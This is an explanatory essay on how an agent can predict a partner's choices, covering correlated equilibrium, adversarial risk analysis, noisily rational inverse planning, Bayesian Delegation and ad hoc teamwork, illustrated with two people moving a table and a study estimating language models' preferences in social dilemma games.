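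Kadane and Larkey later argued in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983) that researchers on decision making often confuse claims about how people should choose with claims about how they do choose, and that poor testing of models allows the confusion to persist. If Ana is planning around what Ben will do, a proof that he ought to join her helps her predict that only to the extent that he tends to choose as he should.

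### Can Ana treat Ben like the weather?

Wolfgang Spohn, in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, took much the same position as Kadane and Larkey. He wrote that other people are "just as much parts of the outer world as anything else", though complicated and often very dear ones. On this view, Ana's uncertainty about Ben has the same form as her uncertainty about whether the van will start. Sugden (1991) saw a difficulty for game theory as a whole, because it asks a player to treat the opponent's acts as states of nature while also recognising that the opponent is rational.

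Ana's probabilities for what Ben will do are hard to measure. Decision theorists usually infer a person's probabilities from their choices. Offering Ana a new option does not change the chance of rain, but it might change what Ben does. If she had something better to do than carry the table, he might expect her to do that, and stay away. Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, avoids this problem with a device he credits to Pierpaolo Battigalli. He imagines an exact copy of Ana who can bet on what Ben will do but whose bets make no difference to anyone else. We can vary the copy's options without affecting Ben, so her choices reveal her probabilities. Since Ana is identical to her copy, she should use the same probabilities.

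This supports Kadane and Larkey's first premise, that a player should have probabilities for the other players' moves, but it does little to determine what those probabilities should be. Hammond suggests only that a player should give some positive probability to every rationalizable action.

### What common knowledge of rationality implies

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, agreed with Kadane and Larkey that a player should assign probabilities to everything, including the other players' choices. But he objected that they had ignored how a rational player must allow for the others' reasoning about her. As he read them, they had concluded that Bayesian theory has no implications for what players expect of each other, and had left the question to disciplines such as psychology.

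Aumann proved that rationality does have implications for what players choose, given two assumptions. First, all the players maximise expected utility given what they know, and this is common knowledge. Second, they have a common prior, meaning that before anyone receives private information, they all give the same probabilities to everything that might happen, including each player's choice. The probabilities of their joint choices then form what he called a correlated equilibrium.

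We can picture this with an imaginary adviser who picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities both players know, and tells each player only their own action. The probabilities are a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by ignoring the advice while the other follows it. The advice stands for whatever private information leads each player to choose as they do.

For example, suppose that both know Ben likes lifting, and that the adviser uses these probabilities:

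| | Ben goes to lift | Ben does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes to lift** | 50% | 10% |
| **Ana packs** | 10% | 30% |

If Ana's advice is to go to the table, the chance that Ben is also there is 50 out of 60, or about 83 per cent, so she should go. If her advice is to pack, the chance is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent, which is below the 60 per cent she needs, so she should pack. The chances are the same for Ben, who needs only 40 per cent, so he should follow his advice too. This pattern is therefore a correlated equilibrium. Since both always lifting and neither ever lifting are also correlated equilibria, Ana can't work out from the theorem how likely Ben is to lift.

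Even this result depends heavily on the common prior, which Aumann called the only part of his model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. In his example, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Under ordinary game theory, each player has a single recommended strategy, and following these strategies gives one player 1 and the other −1. Without a common prior, both can be perfectly rational, ignore the recommended strategies, and each expect to win 3.

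Aumann defends the assumption by contrasting beliefs with tastes. People try to have unbiased probabilities, ask experts for them, and criticise each other for wishful thinking, whereas it would be silly to look for unbiased tastes. He argues that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. But Ana and Ben have not had the same information, so to apply the theorem they would have to reason as if from a starting point at which they did. Hédoin (2016), in *Game Theory, Game Situations and Rational Expectations*, says that the common prior and common knowledge of rationality are standard in economics but controversial. He applies a philosophical theory of belief to both and finds in it no satisfactory justification for common knowledge of rationality. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic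 Conflict*, also disputes the theorem's interpretation and argues that Bayesian rationality does not inevitably lead to correlated equilibrium.

The deduction works best when the players' interests are opposed. Aumann and Drèze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, show that with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, a player in a two-person zero-sum game can rationally expect only one payoff. In other games, there may be several payoffs a player can rationally expect. Hédoin works through a contest in which a player who chooses the aggressive action can rationally expect a payoff of 5, and a player who chooses the peaceful action can rationally expect 2.5.

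Deducing the other player's choice from rationality is open to doubt even between enemies. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, discusses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's analysis of Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes is on a train to Dover whose only stop on the way is Canterbury, and Moriarty is following in a special train. In the only equilibrium, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6 and Moriarty stops there with probability 0.4, which gives Holmes a 52 per cent chance of escape. In the story, Holmes predicts that Moriarty will go straight to Dover, gets off at Canterbury, and watches Moriarty's train go past. Hammond asks who is to say that Holmes did not do better than the equilibrium. He thinks a Nash equilibrium is plausible when the players have good reason to hold the expectations behind it. Otherwise, he thinks it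 deserves no more attention than any other combination of rationalizable choices.

### Harsanyi's games of incomplete information

In the disputed cases so far, the players knew each other's utilities. Harsanyi had already shown how to drop that assumption in papers published in 1967 and 1968. In his method, each player knows their own type but has only probabilities for the others'. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the resulting beliefs as consistent with a common prior, as though someone had drawn the players at random from populations in which everyone knows how common each type is.

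A strategy in such a game specifies an action for every type a player might be. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player is choosing a best response to the other players' strategies, given what that type believes. For Ana, who has only one type, this means choosing the action a with the highest value of:

EU(a) = sum over Ben's types t of P(t) × U_Ana(a, what type t does)

In the original example, Ben sees Ana's move before he chooses. If he always picks his best action, he joins exactly when he likes lifting. The probability p that he likes lifting is then also the probability that he joins, so Ana's threshold for p is still 0.6. The table gives the expected utility of each action and what she loses if she treats Ben as certain to be one type or the other.

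| p | Carrying | Packing | Loss if Ana is sure he likes lifting | Loss if Ana is sure he has a bad back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

If p is 0.5 and Ana plans as if Ben certainly likes lifting, she starts carrying when she should pack, and her expected payoff is 1 lower. Planning for whichever type is more likely is a better shortcut. With it, she makes the wrong choice only if p is between 0.5 and 0.6, and she then loses less than 1 in expectation. This shortcut would be much worse if packing were worth 9 to her. She should then carry only if p is above 0.9, and planning for the more likely type could lower her expected payoff by almost 4.

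None of this requires Ben to have a view about Ana. But if they choose at the same time and Ben likes lifting, he needs one, because he goes to the table only if he thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that she will be there.

Suppose it is common knowledge that p is 0.5. The probability that Ben lifts can't be more than 0.5, so Ana packs. Ben can work this out, so he stays away even if he loves lifting. This is the only equilibrium for any p below 0.6. If p is 0.8, it is still an equilibrium, but there is another in which Ana goes to the table and Ben does too if he likes lifting. Her expected utility in that equilibrium is 8. Ana can use types to represent her doubts about Ben's back, but they don't determine which equilibrium she should expect.

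The common prior also rules out some realistic misunderstandings. Ana may be 80 per cent confident that Ben likes lifting, while Ben believes she is only 50 per cent confident. He will stay away because he expects her to pack. If she doesn't know that he underestimates her confidence, she may go to the table and wait for him. This can't happen in a standard Bayesian game, because both players know the prior and each knows that the other knows it.

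### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis, which comes from research on security, is the method that follows Kadane and Larkey most directly. The analyst takes the side of one agent and looks for that agent's best action using only that agent's beliefs, without needing to find an equilibrium. She still considers the other agent's rationality. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that she solves the other agent's decision problem herself and puts probability distributions on whatever she doesn't know about it.

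El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, sets out the procedure for an opponent who moves second and sees what the first agent has done. With Ana and Ben in the two roles, it goes like this:

1. Ana writes down a probability distribution over the utilities Ben might have, and another over the probabilities he might give to the outcomes of their actions. (He may think that the table will probably get stuck in the doorway.)
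2. She draws one utility and one set of probabilities at random from these distributions.
3. For a given action of her own, she works out which action has the highest expected utility for a Ben who has that utility and those probabilities.
4. She repeats the draw many times. The share of draws in which Ben does b is her estimate of P(b | a), the probability that he does b if she does a.
5. Once she has done this for each of her own actions, she picks the one with the highest expected utility.

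In symbols, where s is an outcome:

Ana's choice = the a that maximises the sum over b and s of P(b | a) × P(s | a, b) × U_Ana(a, b, s)

In this formula, P(s | a, b) is Ana's own probability for the outcome. Ben's probabilities affect only the prediction of what he will do.

Suppose Ana stops dividing the possible Bens into two types and instead thinks that helping with the table could be worth anything from 0 to 6 to him, with all values equally likely, and that doing something else is worth 2. He joins whenever helping is worth more than 2, which covers four sixths of the range, so the probability that he joins is 2/3. Carrying has an expected utility of about 6.7, so Ana should start on the table.

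She doesn't need random draws for a case this simple, but enough of them would give the same answer. With ten draws, the share in which Ben joins would fall below 0.6 about one time in five, and she would wrongly pack. With a thousand, this would almost never happen.

Ana would also have made the right choice by treating Ben's utility as known and equal to its average. Helping is worth 3 to him on average, which is more than 2, so she would have predicted that he would join. But suppose Ben is halfway through a film, and doing something else is worth 2.8 to him. He would now join with a probability of only 3.2/6, or about 0.53, so she should pack. If she used the average, she would still count on his help, because 3 is more than 2.8. Using the average leads her to the wrong choice whenever Ben's alternative is worth between 2.4 and 3.

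If they choose at the same time, Ana also needs a distribution over what Ben expects her to do. Suppose doing something else is again worth 2 to him, and Ana is sure he sees an 80 per cent chance that she will be at the table. He will then come only if helping is worth more than 2.5 to him, because he might make the trip for nothing. The probability that he comes falls to 3.5/6, or about 0.58, and she should pack. If she has no idea what he expects, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that he comes falls to 0.30. Banks and colleagues note that this extra distribution can be hard to obtain, because Ana has to think about how Ben analyses her problem.

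### What Ana has to supply

Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, count the probability distributions each approach needs in a simple game where n players choose at the same time. Adversarial risk analysis needs n − 1, one for each of the other players, while a Bayesian game needs n(n − 1), because every player has a distribution for each of the others. With five players, that is 4 distributions compared with 20. Joshi and colleagues add that researchers have proposed ways to analyse Bayesian games without a common prior, but that these are not widely used.

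The comparison slightly understates the work that adversarial risk analysis requires. To get her one distribution over Ben's actions, Ana may need several others, for his utility, his view of the possible outcomes and his expectations of her. She could avoid these by estimating his actions directly from past cases, as she did with the twelve house moves, but then she would not be using the fact that he chooses sensibly. Banks and colleagues list what an analyst must assess under each of several assumptions about how the other agent thinks, and conclude that all of them require significant effort.

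They also point out that the analyst may be unsure which of these assumptions is right. Their example is a sealed-bid auction for a first edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory. If Daphne hasn't been able to examine the book, she doesn't know its condition. She doesn't know what it is worth to Apollo, the other bidder, or how much money he has. She also doesn't know whether he will work out an equilibrium bid, offer some fraction of what the book is worth to him, or do something else. Banks and colleagues call this last doubt "concept uncertainty", and Daphne can use it to allow for the semirational bidders Rothkopf had in mind.

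Ana can also allow for the possibility that Ben will not weigh up his options and will simply carry on with what he is doing. If he sees her move first and would join with probability 2/3 after weighing them up, a 15 per cent chance that he doesn't weigh them up lowers the probability that he joins to 0.57, which is enough to change her decision. To start on the table, she has to be at least 90 per cent sure that Ben will compare the two options, even if she has described his preferences perfectly.

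Exact calculations can also become too large to be practical. El-Amine considers two opponents who each divide their resources between several targets, in steps of a tenth. An exact solution takes over a million computations with two targets and about ten quadrillion with five, where El-Amine uses a simulation-based method instead. Two people with a table and some boxes have few enough options to avoid this problem, but a robot planning a long task with a person might have too many.

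### From opponents to partners

The formula works with any utility for Ben, including one that gives weight to Ana's interests, so he need not be her enemy. Banks and colleagues introduce the method with the example of an employee who wants a raise and should begin by understanding what the boss values and how the boss will decide.

Some arguments for the method, however, depend on having an opponent. Banks and colleagues report a complaint that game theory is too pessimistic because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, so the defender may spend resources on protection she doesn't need. Carroll and colleagues found with their kitchen agents that the same assumption of perfect play is too optimistic when the partner shares the planner's goal. A distribution over the other agent's actions can correct either error.

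Another argument is that terrorists and hackers hide their preferences, so nobody can expect those preferences to be common knowledge. But Ben may have no reason to hide his. If Ana is unsure about his back, she may do better to ask him than to construct a probability distribution, and she can also learn about it by watching him.

The most important difference is that a partner's wrong prediction is usually bad for both. If Ben wrongly expects Ana to pack, they both lose the chance to move the table together. Adversarial risk analysis finds a good action for Ana given her beliefs about Ben, but if Ben does the same, nothing ensures that their beliefs are compatible. Harsanyi's common prior would rule out some of these mismatches, but it assumes that Ana and Ben start from the same beliefs, which they may not.

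Cooperative applications are hard to find. Joshi and colleagues list uses of the method in piracy, counter-terrorism, urban security and cyber-security. Only one use they list, on autonomous social agents, sounds at all like joint action. The largest practical example El-Amine found was for a railway operator worried about pickpockets and fare evaders. El-Amine says the method can be extended to allies and suggests coordination games for future study, such as one in which a group of people are all willing to take part in a revolution.

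## How can a partner's preferences be inferred from imperfect choices?

Ana can learn about Ben's preferences by watching what he does. But when he walked past the armchair, she had to guess how likely he would be to do that if he liked lifting, and how likely if he had a bad back. Inverse planning replaces these guesses with a calculation. Planning starts from what an agent wants and works out what it will do. In inverse planning, an observer assumes a rule that leads from preferences to actions, uses it to calculate how probable the observed actions would be under each set of preferences, and then applies Bayes' rule:

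P(utility | actions) is proportional to P(actions | utility) × P(utility)

Ana will become far too certain about Ben's preferences if she uses the simplest rule, which is that he always chooses his best option. Suppose she takes hold of the table and he does something else. Under this rule, a Ben who likes lifting would never do that, so p, her probability that he likes lifting, drops to 0, and no later evidence can raise it. If he then helps her with an equally heavy sofa, neither type of Ben would have done both things, so Bayes' rule gives no answer.

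### Noisily rational choice

The most common remedy is to assume that Ben makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often than cheap ones. Researchers call this noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational choice:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum over all available actions of exp(β × value)

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The number β measures how reliably Ben picks the better option. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always choosing his best option.

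Suppose β is 1 and Ben sees Ana start on the table. If he likes lifting, joining is worth 5 to him and doing something else is worth 2, so he joins with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²), or 0.953. If he has a bad back, joining is worth only 1, so he joins with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e²), or 0.269. The table shows how the results change with β, starting from p = 0.5.

| β | Ben joins if he likes lifting | Ben joins if he has a bad back | Expected utility of carrying | p after one refusal |
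|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.574 | 0.475 | 5.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 6.11 | 0.06 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.007 | 5.03 | under 0.001 |

With β at 1, carrying is worth 6.11 to Ana and packing is worth 6, so she should start on the table. If Ben never made mistakes, carrying would be worth only 5 and she should pack. His mistakes make carrying more valuable because he is more likely to join by mistake than to refuse by mistake. If he has a bad back, he loses only 1 by joining, so he joins more than a quarter of the time. If he likes lifting, he loses 3 by refusing, so he rarely refuses. With β at 0.1, Ana should pack even if she is certain that he likes lifting, because he wouldn't join often enough to make carrying worthwhile.

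β also determines how much Ana learns. One refusal lowers p from 0.5 to 0.06 if β is 1, but only to 0.45 if β is 0.1, since a Ben who chooses almost at random often refuses things he would enjoy. She would need to see about thirteen such refusals to bring p down to 0.06. An observer who overestimates β will therefore read too much into a single choice.

The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities. If Ana multiplied all of Ben's utilities by a hundred, then under the noisily rational rule he would almost never make a mistake, unless she also divided β by a hundred.

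### How people judge each other's choices

Ben's utility includes how much he cares about Ana, and people seem to infer such concern roughly as inverse planning describes. *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments, each with 40 people recruited online. In a typical case, someone takes two treats from a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, knowing the next person will get the rest. Participants learned what the chooser liked and believed about the next person's tastes, then rated how much the chooser valued each person's preferences.

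In the model, the chooser is noisily rational and has this utility:

U = w(self) × own reward + w(other) × expected reward of the other person

The expected reward is an average over the preferences the chooser thinks the other person might have. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the two weights from the choice.

When the chooser preferred brownies and didn't know what the next person liked, participants judged her considerate if she took one of each treat and selfish if she took both brownies. The judgements reversed when she knew that the next person preferred cupcakes. Taking both brownies then left both people with their favourites, while taking one of each suggested that she didn't care. Similarly, if Ben takes all the books and leaves Ana the kitchen things, she can't tell whether he was being kind unless she knows which he thought she would rather pack.

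In the three experiments of this kind, the correlation between the model's predictions and participants' average ratings was between 0.87 and 0.91. Davis and colleagues compared the model with two rules, one based only on how much the chooser gave up and the other only on how well the other person did. In the second experiment, the correlations for these rules were 0.58 and 0.01. The model also had to include the assumption that a second brownie is less enjoyable than the first. Without it, any pair of treats is worth the same on average to a stranger, so leaving one of each is no more considerate than leaving two brownies.

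In the fourth experiment, participants instead learned how much the chooser cared about the other person and judged whether she knew that person's tastes. They expected caring choosers to know more, but they also used the choice itself as evidence. If a caring chooser who liked burgers took two veggie wraps and left both burgers, participants concluded that she knew the other person wanted burgers.

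These correlations describe average ratings, so individual participants may have reasoned differently. Participants also had most of the relevant facts, which Ana usually would not. An earlier paper, *Reasoning about social attitudes with uncertain beliefs* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2021), found support for the same approach both when people predicted choices and when they explained them. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) adds envy and guilt to the motives an observer might infer.

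### Inferring which part of the job a partner is doing

Even if Ana and Ben agree about what to move and both like lifting, Ana still has to work out whether Ben is heading for the table or the bookcase. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this, called Bayesian Delegation, in *Too Many Cooks*. They tested it in kitchens modelled on Overcooked, where the cooks all want to finish a dish quickly but cannot communicate. Making a salad, for example, breaks down into sub-tasks such as chopping the tomato, chopping the lettuce and putting both on a plate.

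Each agent keeps a probability for every possible allocation of cooks to sub-tasks, including allocations in which two cooks share one. It works as follows:

1. The agent rules out sub-tasks that nobody can start yet and gives a higher prior to allocations that the cooks could complete quickly.
2. After each move, it calculates how likely every cook would be to make that move under each allocation. It uses the noisily rational rule with β at 1.3, and the value of a move depends on how far it helps to finish the cook's sub-task.
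3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the most likely allocation.
4. If that allocation gives the cooks different sub-tasks, the agent predicts how each of the others would carry out theirs if everyone else stood still, and plans its own best route given those movements. If they share a sub-task, it works out what a single planner controlling all of them would do, and carries out its own part.

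The agent includes itself in the allocations and uses only the moves that everyone can see, ignoring its own private intentions. Two agents that watch the same moves can therefore reach the same view of who is doing what, although small differences in their calculations can prevent this.

Wang and colleagues tested agents on three recipes in three kitchens, with 20 runs of each combination. Pairs of Bayesian Delegation agents took 35.3 time steps on average and completed 98 per cent of the sub-tasks. Pairs of agents that chose whichever sub-task they could finish fastest took 71.1 steps and completed 57 per cent. Teams of three Bayesian Delegation agents took 34.5 steps.

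Much of the advantage came from the prior. Pairs of agents that kept this prior without updating it took 37.6 steps, while pairs that started from equal probabilities and updated them took 50.4. Learning from the partner's actions mattered most for harder tasks. In one kitchen, neither agent could make the salad alone, and the pair could assemble it in several orders. Agents that didn't learn often got stuck there, each holding something the other needed to pick up.

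With partners of the other types, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps on average, only slightly fewer than the 48.8 taken by agents that started from equal probabilities and updated them. All the partners in these tests were programs. The method also needs much more computation as the number of cooks grows, because each agent has to plan for all the others as well as for itself.

Bayesian Delegation acts on the single most likely allocation, which can be a mistake if another is nearly as likely and a wrong guess has serious consequences. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) has a robot plan for all the possibilities at once. In its simulated workshop, a person and a robot have to work together to repair each of two broken machines. The person prefers to start with either the left machine or the right one, and the robot initially considers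 both preferences equally likely. The method generates noisily rational behaviour for each preference, treats the person's actual behaviour as a hidden part of the situation, and computes the robot's best response to the whole distribution. The robot could complete the repairs under this uncertainty, as long as the model of the person was detailed enough to cover the whole job.

### Errors that repeat

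The noisily rational rule assumes that each mistake is random and independent of the others. That assumption fails if Ben likes lifting but has headphones on and never notices when Ana needs help, because he will fail to help her every time.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a commuter who can take any of three routes to work. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the commuter only wants to get to work quickly, the standard model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day. The earlier choices don't change the prediction because, in the model, each choice depends only on the known preferences and a new random error.

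Their alternative assumes that people are noisily rational about whole policies:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

A good policy is still more likely than a bad one, but a person who has a bad policy sticks to it. Suppose Ana knows that Ben likes lifting and considers only two policies, "always join" and "never join", with probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047. Her first prediction is the same as the standard rule's with β at 1. If Ben refuses once, the standard rule still gives a probability of 0.953 that he will join next time, while the policy version gives 0. Laidlaw and Dragan avoid this abrupt change by including policies that mix actions, with a separate setting for how consistent policies tend to be.

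There are far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current situation and a random set of numbers, so that each set produces a different policy. They rewarded the network for producing policies that were good at the task and different from each other. This step uses no recordings of people, but it requires knowing what the person is trying to achieve.

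They tested the method on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing Overcooked. The standard noisily rational model predicted people's next moves no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The policy version did almost as well as a program trained to imitate people, and it adapted to a new player within a game of under three minutes. The players' goal was known, so the standard model's failure came from its wrong account of their errors. An observer who used that model to infer an unknown goal would probably get it wrong.

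Laidlaw and Dragan also trained cooking agents to work with each model of people, then paired them with a program that stood in for a human. Agents trained with the policy version did consistently better than those trained with the standard model. Surprisingly, letting an agent remember its partner's earlier moves made little difference, perhaps only because such agents are hard to train. It is therefore unclear whether adapting to the individual partner helped, or whether the agents just benefited from training with a more realistic variety of partners.

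### The same behaviour can have many explanations

Ben has refused to help with the table, the sofa and the bookcase, and three explanations fit everything Ana has seen. He may dislike lifting and be choosing well. He may like lifting but keep failing to notice that Ana needs help. Or he may have no preference and be in the habit of packing boxes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences. They split behaviour into preferences and a decision procedure, which turns preferences into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. We can always define a decision procedure that produces a given behaviour, whatever the person wants. The argument assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so collecting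 more observations can't help.

Without assumptions about how a person's preferences lead to their choices, anything a helper does could be very bad for that person, because some set of preferences that fits the person's behaviour would make the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation favours silly ones, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One silly explanation is that Ben wants nothing and just does what he does. Another is that at every moment he wants to do exactly what he is doing. A third is that he would always rather do anything else and always picks what he wants least. Each of these takes hardly any more code than a description of his behaviour. A sensible explanation, in which he likes lifting but gives up easily when he is tired,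 contains more information, so its program is likely to be longer. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which his preferences are reversed and he reliably acts against them.

Part of this argument is only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the language is reasonable, but what counts as reasonable is an open question.

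If Ana only wants to predict whether Ben will help with the next heavy object, she may not need to choose between the explanations, since they all predict that he won't. Their predictions differ once she changes the situation, for example by calling out to him. This may get him to help if he isn't noticing, but it won't change his mind about lifting if he dislikes it.

### Assumptions and different settings

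Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions that observation can't supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

If Ana assumes only that Ben is noisily rational with β above 0, she rules out the possibility that he reliably acts against his own preferences. So if he joins more than half the time, he must prefer joining, but she can't tell how strongly. Suppose that doing something else is worth 2 to him and he joins 73 per cent of the time. The rule gives that percentage whether joining is worth 3 with β at 1 or 12 with β at 0.1.

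She can distinguish these by watching him in a different setting. If a good film is on, so that doing something else is worth 4, the first Ben joins only 27 per cent of the time and the second still joins 69 per cent. She needs to know how much the film changes the value of his alternative, and she has to assume that β stays the same, which may well be false. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes models in which β varies between situations. These are more realistic but allow more explanations of the same choices.

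Zhang, Wu and Jokinen give an example in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time* of how observing choices in different settings can separate a preference from the effort needed to satisfy it. On the first day, Janice takes tea when the coffee is on a high shelf. On the second day, she climbs on a stool to get the tea, but the coffee is higher still. On the third day, both are within easy reach and she takes the coffee. Although she chose tea twice, the best explanation is that she prefers coffee and dislikes climbing.

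A Bayesian model of this reasoning accounted for 78 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.78) in the average judgements of ten people who watched robots choose between two charging stations at different distances. The model was not fitted to these judgements, and its inferences were generally more cautious than theirs. The model was built on the assumption that the robots sensibly traded distance against preference, and the participants assumed this too. Without some assumption like this, an observer cannot infer a preference from choices in different settings. This kind of model also leaves out the possibility that a partner who knows someone is watching may choose actions to inform the observer.

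### Estimating the preferences and errors of language models

The largest test of this approach on AI agents estimates preferences and errors at the same time. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They describe what a language model wants with this utility, apart from a fixed scaling factor:

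U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × gap between the payoffs + e × environmental outcome

The weights m, q and e measure how much the agent cares about money, equality and the environment. A negative q means the agent likes inequality. The share a measures altruism, from 0 for an agent that values only its own payoff to 1 for one that values only its partner's. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1. Without this condition, doubling all three weights and halving β would not change the probability of any choice, so an observer could infer only the ratios between the weights from the agent's choices.

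Five further numbers describe how the agent turns these preferences into choices. One is β. The others are how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead (ω), how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses completely at random (ε). The last two steps combine like this:

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action, looking ahead) + ω × P(action, one round only)] + ε / number of actions

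Abels and colleagues assigned prior probabilities to all the preferences and errors, then used Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explained the choices. For instance, if an agent contributes little to a common fund, the estimate can include both selfishness and short-sightedness as possible explanations.

The agents played three games for one to five rounds. In each round, the agent and a scripted partner received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

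- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token contributed returns less than a token to the contributor, but more than a token to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players contribute towards a threshold. If they fall short, they may lose some of what they kept.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is how much effort a player puts into extracting a shared resource. Too much extraction lowers the returns and can destroy the resource.

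The games also had environmental consequences, which the instructions stated separately from the tokens. Each game had 500 versions, with different stakes, starting wealth and partners. The agent always knew the rule its partner would follow.

Abels and colleagues also gave each language model 15 tests of preferences, such as dividing money with someone or choosing between payment and an environmental benefit. Ten were established tests and five were their own. With no instructions about what to value, all three models appeared to give about equal weight to their own payoff and the other person's, and a high weight to the environment. But in the games, the models' estimated altruism was close to zero and they gave less weight to the environment.

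To see whether this affected predictions, Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict play in the final round. For every language model and every game, the agent earned more for itself than predicted. Poor planning can't explain the difference, because there is nothing left to plan for in the final round. Environmental outcomes were also often, though not always, worse than predicted.

The models were then given 24 profiles, written in ordinary language, that specified what to value. The profiles put all the weight on money, equality or the environment, divided it between two of them, or spread it over all three. Separate versions covered liking and disliking inequality and three levels of altruism, and one profile specified caring about nothing.

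The estimated preferences broadly followed the instructions. Excluding agents told to care about nothing, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the tests. The models followed extreme instructions better than balanced ones. Agents told to give money a weight of one third and agents told to give it one half had estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. Agents told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

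Abels and colleagues tested the full model on versions of the games that they had not used to fit it. It predicted choices better than a perfect maximiser of the instructed preferences, and better than a model that kept those preferences and fitted only the errors. It also generally did better than a model that fitted the preferences but allowed almost no errors. Departures from the instructed preferences and errors in play therefore both helped to explain the agents' choices.

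The estimates carried over fairly well between games. A model fitted in one game, without access to the instructions, usually predicted the most likely choice in another at least as accurately as a perfect maximiser of the instructed preferences. The exceptions were Qwen's play in the common-pool dilemma and Muse's play in the public goods game when predicted from the common-pool dilemma. The fitted model also gave much higher probabilities to the choices agents made, but this is a weaker result because a perfect maximiser gives almost no probability to any mistake. Predictions of the players' payoffs and the environmental outcomes were mixed. The collective-risk dilemma was the most informative game to observe.

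If Ben were a language model, Ana would therefore learn more about his environmental and financial priorities by watching him in one of these games than by giving him the 15 tests. That may not hold for people, because some of these tests predict people's behaviour when money is at stake. Abels and colleagues also used only one wording for each game and each profile, so they don't know how much the estimates depend on phrasing.

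The paper acknowledges that fitting preferences and errors together does not prove there is only one way to separate them. Its agents also had the unusual advantage of knowing exactly how their partners would behave. Without that knowledge, an agent might contribute nothing in the collective-risk dilemma because it wrongly expected its partner to contribute nothing, and the model could misclassify this as selfishness.

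## Can an agent plan with a partner without modelling its preferences?

So far Ana has mostly predicted what Ben will do from what he wants. She could instead list a few ways he might behave, without asking why, and see which best fits his actions. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, give the example of playing Rock-Paper-Scissors against a stranger. From experience, we can guess some rules the stranger might follow, such as copying our last move or choosing whatever would have won the last round. We then check these rules against the stranger's moves and plan using the ones that have predicted them best.

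AI researchers developed this approach for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met, without agreeing on anything in advance.

### Planning over a set of policies

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2013) turned the idea into a general method called Harsanyi–Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). The name refers to Harsanyi's types and to Richard Bellman's equation for planning several steps ahead. A type in HBA is a complete policy, which takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each action the partner might take next, so the partner doesn't have to be maximising anything.

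HBA works like this:

1. The designer supplies a set of policies the partner might have. Experts can write them by hand, or a program can generate them from the rules of the task or from records of past behaviour.
2. The agent gives each policy a prior probability.
3. Each time the partner acts, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. For each of its own actions, the agent works out the expected total payoff over the next few moves, and it picks the action with the highest.

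The third step uses this formula, where θ is a policy:

P(θ | history) is proportional to P(θ) × product over the partner's past actions of P(action | history before it, θ)

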